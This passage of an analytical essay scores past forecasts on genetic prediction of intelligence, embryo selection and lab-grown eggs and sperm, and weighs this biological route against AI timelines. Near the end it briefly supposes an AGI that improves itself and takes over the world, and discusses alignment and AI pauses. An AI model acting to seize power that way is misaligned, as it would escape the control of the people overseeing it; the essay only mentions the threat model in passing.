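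Turkheimer also predicted that samples in the hundreds of thousands would yield "a few" significant variants with tiny effects. He was right that the effects would be tiny, but the 2018 studies found 148 and 205 regions.

Hsu replied within days in *Eric, why so gloomy?* (2013). He agreed that how DNA builds a brain might remain beyond detailed understanding for some time, but he was optimistic about prediction, which he thought would require data from millions of people. So they disagreed mainly about whether scores would improve, and Hsu was right that they would. Turkheimer has since repeated that behavioural genetics is not headed for a "golden future" in which researchers understand intelligence down to the genome, and nothing has yet proved him wrong.

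Others dismissed the findings more broadly. Scientific American's *Quest for Intelligence Genes Churns Out More Dubious Results* came from a blogger who had attacked behavioural genetics for more than 20 years. For most of that time "dubious" was a fair description of the published genes, but it doesn't fit the genome-wide results, since all three of the 2013 education variants replicated. The post gave no deadline, so it can't be scored on timing.

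### The scores

The table applies the same rules to every forecaster. "Conditional" means the forecaster predicted what a sample would show but not when the sample would exist.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plomin and Crabbe | 2000 | Psychology awash in specific genes | 2005 | First hits for intelligence in 2015 | Late, by a factor of 3 |
| Turkheimer | 2000 | Gene findings will rarely add up to a causal theory | None | No such theory | Still open |
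| Khan, quoting Hsu | About 2011 | Genes for a significant fraction of IQ differences | 2021 | 7–10% in 2018 | Barely met |
| Hsu | 2011 | 100,000 to a million genomes with trait data capture a good fraction of additive variance | 2016 | No such collection in time | Untestable |
| Zhao Bowen, BGI | 2013 | First findings that summer | 2013 | None published | Missed, by a factor of over 20 |
| Daniel MacArthur | 2013 | BGI's project unlikely to yield much useful data | None | No results published | Still open |
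| Hsu, in *On the verge* | 2013 | First significant variants may be close | 2018 | 2015 | Met |
| Turkheimer | 2013 | Scores won't improve with larger samples | None | From 1.7% to 16.4% | Missed |
| Rietveld's team | 2013 | Education scores improve, up to about 22% | None | 12–16% in 2022 | Met so far |
| Hsu, in Muehlhauser | 2013 | Over a million people genotyped, few with test scores | 2018 | 1.1 million and 300,000 | Met |
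| Hsu, in Muehlhauser | 2013 | Millions of people yield 50% of the variance in g | Conditional | About 319,000 people tested | Untestable |
| Shulman | 2013 | Tenfold samples | 2015 | 2018 | Late, by a factor of 2.5 |
| Shulman | 2013 | Several times the gain from embryo selection | 2023 | At most double by 2018, with no better score by 2023 | Missed |
| Hsu | 2014 | A million people for height | 2019 | 5.4 million, published in 2022 | Late, by a factor of up to 1.6 |
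| Hsu | 2014 | A million people yield 60–70% of the variance | Conditional | About 40% for height | Missed for height |
| Hsu | 2014 | A million people for intelligence | 2024 | About 319,000 | Missed, by a factor of at least 1.2 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 2014 | Up to about 11.5 IQ points from the best of ten embryos | Conditional on a nearly complete score | No such score | Still open |
| Kirkegaard | 2016 | 90% chance that embryo selection is worth its cost | 2021 | Sample large enough, but no seller | Met on paper |
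| Gwern | 2016 | Common variants explain over 33% of current test scores | None | 19–23% | Missed |
| Plomin and von Stumm | 2018 | New education score explains over 10% of intelligence | 2018 | 7–10% | Narrowly missed |
| Plomin and von Stumm | 2018 | Consumer companies offer IQ scores | None | On sale within a few years | Met |
| Hsu | 2019 | Accurate IQ predictors | 2029 | 16.4% in 2026 | Still open |
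| Hsu, in *Three models* | By 2021 | A company will select embryos for high intelligence | None | At least two do | Met |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | 0.259 for the best score | End of 2026 | 0.164, or 0.27 corrected | Still open |

### What separated good forecasts from bad

Forecasters did better once they had measured effects to work from. In 2000 Plomin and Crabbe had no reliable effect size for any gene, and their forecast was off by a factor of three. Plomin and von Stumm, who could extrapolate from a series of published scores, missed by a few percentage points.

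The accuracy of forecasts also depended on which measurement people used as the limit. Those who used SNP heritability, such as Rietveld's team, set limits that still stand. Hsu used 60–70%, close to the heritability found in twin studies, and his forecast for a sample of a million people was off by a factor of about two. His forecast of 50% from "millions" looks doubtful for the same reason. Common variants could explain at most about 35% of the differences in ability, so reaching 50% would also require finding a large share of the rare variants.

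Forecasts of what a sample would reveal have been more accurate than forecasts of when it would exist, but they also ran less risk of being proved wrong. Hsu's guess for height failed when it was checked, but his guess for intelligence has not been checked because nobody has tested a million people. A forecaster who gives only the conditions for a result may know genetics well, but readers still can't tell whether to expect that result in five years or fifty.

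Most of the errors about dates came from watching the price of genotyping, when studies of intelligence also need people to take a cognitive test. In 2013 Muehlhauser gave the price of genotyping one person as about $200, and Gwern gave it as $20 for 2016. The number of tested people in the largest study grew by only 6% between 2018 and 2026, although extending the price trend would have suggested enormous studies by the early 2020s.

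Hsu had identified this problem himself. In 2013 he told Muehlhauser that test scores would be the main difficulty and that he couldn't say when a million would be available. In 2014 he suggested a decade. He allowed extra time because intelligence is harder to measure than height, but he still argued from falling genotyping costs. His 2013 answer, which gave no date, was the better forecast.

Almost everyone also assumed that greater accuracy would require larger samples, but Herasight's reported gain came from better use of data that other groups already had. Gusev's forecast of little progress was reasonable given the samples available. If an outside test confirms Herasight's figure, he will have made the same kind of mistake as the optimists, considering one factor and overlooking another.

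## How did the delay change the timetable for the biological route to superintelligence?

Writers on superintelligence followed the search for intelligence genes because it might affect who would build advanced AI, and when. If parents could have far more intelligent children, those children might speed up AI research or work out how to make powerful machines safe.

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that helped people estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Users gave separate probabilities for how long Moore's law would last, how much computing power it takes to model a brain, whether a nuclear war would interrupt research, and other factors. Another background factor was "intelligence augmentation of a sort that speeds science". In the model, smarter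 people were therefore a possible cause of earlier AI more than an alternative to it.

The same project described iterated embryo selection, in which researchers would make embryos, read their DNA and pick the ones with the highest polygenic scores. They would then take stem cells from these embryos, turn the cells into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make the next set of embryos. Each round would achieve one generation of selection in a fraction of the time a human generation takes, and only embryos from the last round would be implanted to become children.

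Iterated embryo selection was described 20 years before anyone had a useful genetic score for intelligence. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing the method in its current form in 2009. But a commenter in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the 2013 discussion in which Shulman made his forecasts, found it in a diagram from a 1998 paper on animal breeding by Chris Haley and Peter Visscher. *In vitro eugenics* (Sparrow, 2013) described the method again under that name.

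MIRI, a small AI institute, explained its interest in embryos in *New Paper*, a post from October 2013. It thought iterated embryo selection might be the only way, other than copying a human brain into a computer, to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds that the first general AI would be safe.

### The timetable in 2014

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom thought modest selection among IVF embryos might become feasible within five to ten years, between 2019 and 2024. They expected it to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, although large effects could build up over several generations. They said "very large changes" depended on making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which would allow iterated selection.

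Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, discussed biological enhancement as one of several possible routes. According to *SRG 4*, a summary for an online reading group, he thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He also thought biological enhancement was likely to succeed eventually, because it needed only steady progress in existing technologies, while the path to AI was less clear. Even so, he expected most routes to end in machine superintelligence. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) called human-level machine intelligence very likely if science kept advancing, with superintelligence following shortly afterwards.

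A selected embryo takes about 25 years to become a working researcher. If clinics had started between 2019 and 2024, the first selected children would have reached that age between 2044 and 2049. In 2014, AI experts tended to expect human-level AI around mid-century, according to *SRG 4*. From what was known then, the first selected adults and the first human-level machines could plausibly have arrived in the same decade, and a ten-year delay in genetics seemed like it might matter a lot.

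### What the best of ten embryos would gain

The gain from ordinary selection is easy to calculate. Suppose a couple have ten embryos and a clinic implants the one with the highest polygenic score. Compared with a randomly chosen embryo, the child's expected gain in IQ points is

1.54 × 0.71 × 15 × d.

On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The factor of 0.71 reflects the smaller spread of scores among siblings, 15 converts the result to IQ points, and d is the score's direct effect in standard deviations.

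A 2013 score that explains 2% of the variance has a d of at most 0.14, the square root of 0.02. Herasight's 2026 score has a d of 0.355 on a short test and about 0.45 after correcting for the test's noise. Shulman and Bostrom's simulation gave 11.5 points, which implies a d of about 0.71. Reaching that figure requires a score whose direct effects explain half of the differences in IQ, which is roughly the whole heritability.

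| Score | d | Best of ten | Best of five | Best of ten, if half of transfers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.14 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2026, as measured | 0.355 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 2026, corrected for noise | 0.45 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's simulation | 0.71 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

The simple formula leaves out the losses in the last two columns. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos. Clinics also implant embryos one at a time until one survives, as Gwern's *Embryo selection* describes, so a couple whose first transfer fails has to use the second-best embryo. A couple with five embryos who lose half their transfers could expect to gain about 3 points by using the best score of 2026.

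Sceptics get similar numbers. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, which it presented as the most that any score from genome-wide studies could achieve. Herasight's uncorrected result implies almost exactly the same gain. The two sides disagree about whether 6 points is worth having and whether it is the maximum.

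### From IQ points to research

Raising each child's IQ by a few points would do little for science. One commenter on *New cause area*, a post arguing for investment in human intelligence amplification, pointed out that removing lead from children's surroundings can raise IQ for less than a dollar per point. The author agreed that this would be excellent, but said that humanity most lacks exceptionally able people. Another commenter thought there was a greater shortage of people to put existing ideas into practice, in which case a higher average IQ would matter more.

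Ordinary selection would not produce many exceptional people either. Suppose clinics selected 100,000 children a year, each from the best of ten embryos, and achieved the 7.4-point gain. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 3 of them would have had IQs above 160 without selection, and about 14 with it. A country of 350 million people already has around 11,000 such people, so 25 years of selection on this scale would add fewer than 300. Shulman and Bostrom's judgment of "not drastic" seems right, and would have been right even with a much better score.

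Iterated selection is different because the gains add up. If both parents of an embryo were selected in the previous round, the new embryos start from the level already reached, and choosing the best of ten adds another 6 or 7 points. Five rounds would give roughly 29 to 37 points. With a gain of 30 points, about 2,000 of those 100,000 children would have IQs above 160.

To avoid crossing relatives, five rounds of selection and crossing would have to start with 32 founders, each contributing about 3% of the final child's DNA. A couple who wanted a larger genetic share in the child could use fewer founders, but that would mean crossing close relatives, which reduces the variation that selection depends on and exposes harmful recessive mutations.

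A weak score slows iterated selection but doesn't make it impossible. With the 2013 score, reaching 30 points would take 13 rounds instead of about five. The extra rounds would be a real drawback, since cells pick up mutations while they grow in a dish, and the ones that thrive there sometimes carry changes associated with cancer. Thirteen rounds would also require more than 8,000 unrelated founders, so laboratories would have to cross distant relatives and accept slightly smaller gains. Still, researchers could have made some progress with the genetics of 2013 if they'd had working eggs and sperm from stem cells, which the method requires however good the score is.

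The score would probably become less accurate as embryos move genetically further from the people in the original study, and none of these figures account for that. The score relies on variants that people usually inherit alongside the causal ones, and each generation's reshuffling of DNA breaks some of those links. Nobody knows how far the gains could go. In the 2013 discussion, commenters debated Hsu's speculation that the variants behind intelligence might allow gains of 30 or more standard deviations, as breeders have achieved for some farm animals. One commenter warned against taking this literally, because breeders achieved those gains in traits such as extreme milk yield, which would have been useless or harmful in the wild. Natural selection had presumably already made more of the easy improvements to intelligence.

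### Eggs and sperm from stem cells in 2026

The missing technology has worked in mice for a decade, but getting it to work with human cells has proved much harder. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups.

The most advanced lab-grown human eggs come from Conception, a Californian start-up that announced them in July 2026 (Langtree, 2026, *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*). The company turned blood cells into stem cells and grew them into thousands of "mini-ovaries", small balls of tissue that contain both future eggs and the helper cells that surround them in the body. Some of the future eggs entered meiosis, the division in which chromosomes pair up and exchange DNA, and became primary oocytes, early eggs that in the body would rest for years before maturing. Conception says it is the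 first to make complete follicles, each an egg with its layer of support cells, entirely from stem cells.

The company has not yet grown these eggs to the size at which an IVF doctor would collect them. It thinks this "should be quite doable", because it has already done so with donated human tissue. Animal studies and extensive safety checks would follow. This account comes from the company itself, but the company is fairly candid about how much work remains.

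Lab-grown sperm are at a similarly early stage. In August, Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) reported that a University of Pennsylvania team had turned human skin or blood cells into early-stage sperm cells, the furthest anyone had got. The researchers mixed the human cells with supporting cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the mixture into live mice, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Some of the human cells began meiosis, but none matured fully. In November, *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) described researchers' scrutiny of claims to have made human sperm in the laboratory, and the scientific and safety problems that remained.

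In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University used a shorter method to make eggs from skin cells. The eggs could be fertilised, according to Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone*, but the team expected refining the technique to take at least another decade. Hayashi told Science News, in *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*, that the technique was too inefficient and risky for clinics.

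Even one healthy baby from such cells would be only a first step toward iterated selection, which needs both eggs and sperm and carries any damage from one round into the next. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey by the advocate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, identifies the main obstacle as "epigenomic correction". Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an egg or sperm needs the right marks for an embryo to develop normally, so a laboratory can have a cell with exactly the DNA it wants and still be unable to make a healthy child from it. Gene editing might replace repeated rounds of selection, but it requires knowing which variants are causal, and strong versions face the same problem with chemical marks.

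Benson-Tilsen, who says he isn't a biologist, is optimistic about how soon researchers could solve this. He badly wants the technology and has looked for what is holding it up, which makes it more telling that he says polygenic scores are not the bottleneck.

### If a good score had come sooner

If geneticists had found a score as good as Herasight's in 2015, and clinics had used it at once, the first selected children would now be 11 and would turn 25 in 2040. Children selected in 2026 will turn 25 in 2051, so on this comparison the delay set the timetable back 11 years.

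The table adds other starting dates. The last row uses a Metaculus forecast, quoted on the EA Forum, that put the first live birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells at 2033. The forecast is several years old, and the 2026 results don't suggest an earlier date.

| Scenario | First children | They turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plomin and Crabbe's 2000 forecast comes true, and clinics act at once | 2005 | 2030 |
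| A good score arrives in 2015 | 2015 | 2040 |
| Selection starts at Shulman and Bostrom's latest date | 2024 | 2049 |
| Selection starts with the scores of 2026 | 2026 | 2051 |
| First birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm | 2033 | 2058 |

Childhood takes up more of this timetable than the delay in genetics, and no discovery about DNA can shorten childhood. Even in the first row, which assumes that the most optimistic forecast of 2000 came true on time, the selected children would be 21 today, and most would still be students.

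Genetics did hold back ordinary embryo selection, because IVF and embryo testing already existed in 2015 and the main missing part was a good polygenic score. But the lack of a score accounts for only some of the 11 years. Selecting among ten embryos with the 2018 education score could have gained 4 or 5 IQ points, before allowing for the score's weaker performance between siblings, yet parents still couldn't buy selection for high intelligence in 2021.

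Public attitudes may explain part of this wait. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that attitudes to IVF were similarly unfavorable before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval rose dramatically afterward. If they were right, the birth of the first selected children might change opinion faster than a better score would. In that case, an earlier start would have had a second benefit, earlier public acceptance.

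The delay in genetics has not yet delayed iterated selection. A perfect polygenic score could not have been used for it in 2015, because laboratories could not make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and in 2026 they still can't. The best argument that genetics mattered indirectly is that such a score might have attracted more money to stem-cell research. But infertility already gave companies a large market for lab-made eggs and sperm, and Conception describes its market as infertility.

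The delay therefore set back the version that adds a few IQ points, but it did not change the timetable for iterated selection, the only version that was ever a plausible route to superintelligence.

### The machines came faster

The biggest change since 2014 has been in the timetable for the competing route, AI. By December 2026, AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and did a growing share of the research there.

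The delay arguably made little difference, because selected children could not have reached research careers before 2040 in the 2015 scenario, and few people who follow AI now feel confident that machines will still be short of human level by then. A commenter on *New cause area* similarly wrote that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The commenter suggested making AI safe first, then using it to develop human enhancement faster and more carefully. AI could certainly speed up the stem-cell work, but it couldn't do much to shorten the 20 to 25 years a child needs to become a researcher.

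Biology also lacks the rapid feedback that speeds up machine progress. One reader of *SRG 4* adapted a well-known argument about machines to people: a sufficiently intelligent person could improve the methods for making intelligent people, who could improve them again. This could work in principle, but each round would take about as long as raising a scientist. An AI laboratory can train a new model in months and immediately use it to help develop the next one.

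Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ* (2026) that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years, genetic enhancement of children is "almost totally useless". By AGI he means a system with enough flexible intelligence to improve itself and probably take over the world soon afterwards. But he doubts that anyone should be very confident it will come that soon. He argues that today's systems got most of their abilities by absorbing what people had already written, so their rapid progress is little evidence of whether they can think for themselves. That argument is harder to defend now that AI systems have proved theorems that no human mathematician had managed to prove.

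His other argument depends less on how current AI works. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, that it would be catastrophic if it came too soon, and that a generation of highly enhanced people could prevent the catastrophe. Getting those people in 40 years instead of 50 then reduces the risk by the probability that AGI arrives in between. With a 5% chance each year, this is

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

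or 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year it is about 1 point, which he rightly says would still be worth a lot. At 20%, though, it falls to about a hundredth of a point. The case for starting now therefore depends on how fast one thinks AI is moving, even though the argument was meant to get around that question.

The wait for a good genetic score delayed the first selected adults by 11 years, but it didn't delay the people who might make a difference, who would come from iterated selection or something equally strong. Counting from 2026, selected adults would arrive in 25 years, or in 14 if a good score had come in 2015. By the same formula, the chance of AGI arriving between those dates is 21% at the lower yearly rate and 16% at the middle one. The delay would therefore matter a great deal if the first selected adults could prevent the catastrophe, but a few thousand adults with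 an extra 6 or 7 IQ points could not.

### If AI development stops

The biological route looks more promising if governments or companies slow or halt AI development. *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, a Manifund funding page for the Berkeley Genomics Project, describes a plan to delay AGI until more capable people can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people want. The project thinks the current generation is unlikely to solve it.

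On this view, a pause is useful only if something happens during it. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat while nobody patches the hull. A participant in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an online discussion, thought that people working on alignment now were still the most likely to solve it, but that it would be unfortunate to win a pause and have no plan for using it. Both treat enhancement as a backup that can be worth developing even if people don't expect to need it.

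Making adults smarter instead would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably switch to that approach if anyone funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he doubts it would be faster without such funding. Nobody knows which changes to an adult brain would raise intelligence much, and each experiment could take months or years. For embryos, researchers can learn from the genetic variation that already exists among billions of living people instead of running such experiments. The large studies described earlier, which use this variation, are the one part of the biological route that is more or less ready.

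It is less clear that smarter people would reduce the danger. In a 2013 post, MIRI said it did not know whether iterated selection would help or hurt. A more intelligent population might be wiser about AI. But building AI is easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe, so extra talent might speed up AI development more than safety work. A pause weakens this worry only if it holds while the enhanced generation grows up, and some of that generation might prefer to end it. The commenter who proposed making AI safe first also feared highly intelligent people with bad aims, and wanted research on moral enhancement to accompany any gains in intelligence.

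A pause would also have to be very long. If the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm comes in 2033, and iterated selection is somehow ready by then, the first highly enhanced researchers would start work around 2058, some 32 years from now. Several rounds of selection and their safety studies would probably push that into the 2060s. Benson-Tilsen points out that bringing this date forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. If his reasoning is right, almost all of the next million dollars should go to growing human eggs and sperm rather than to a larger study of intelligence.
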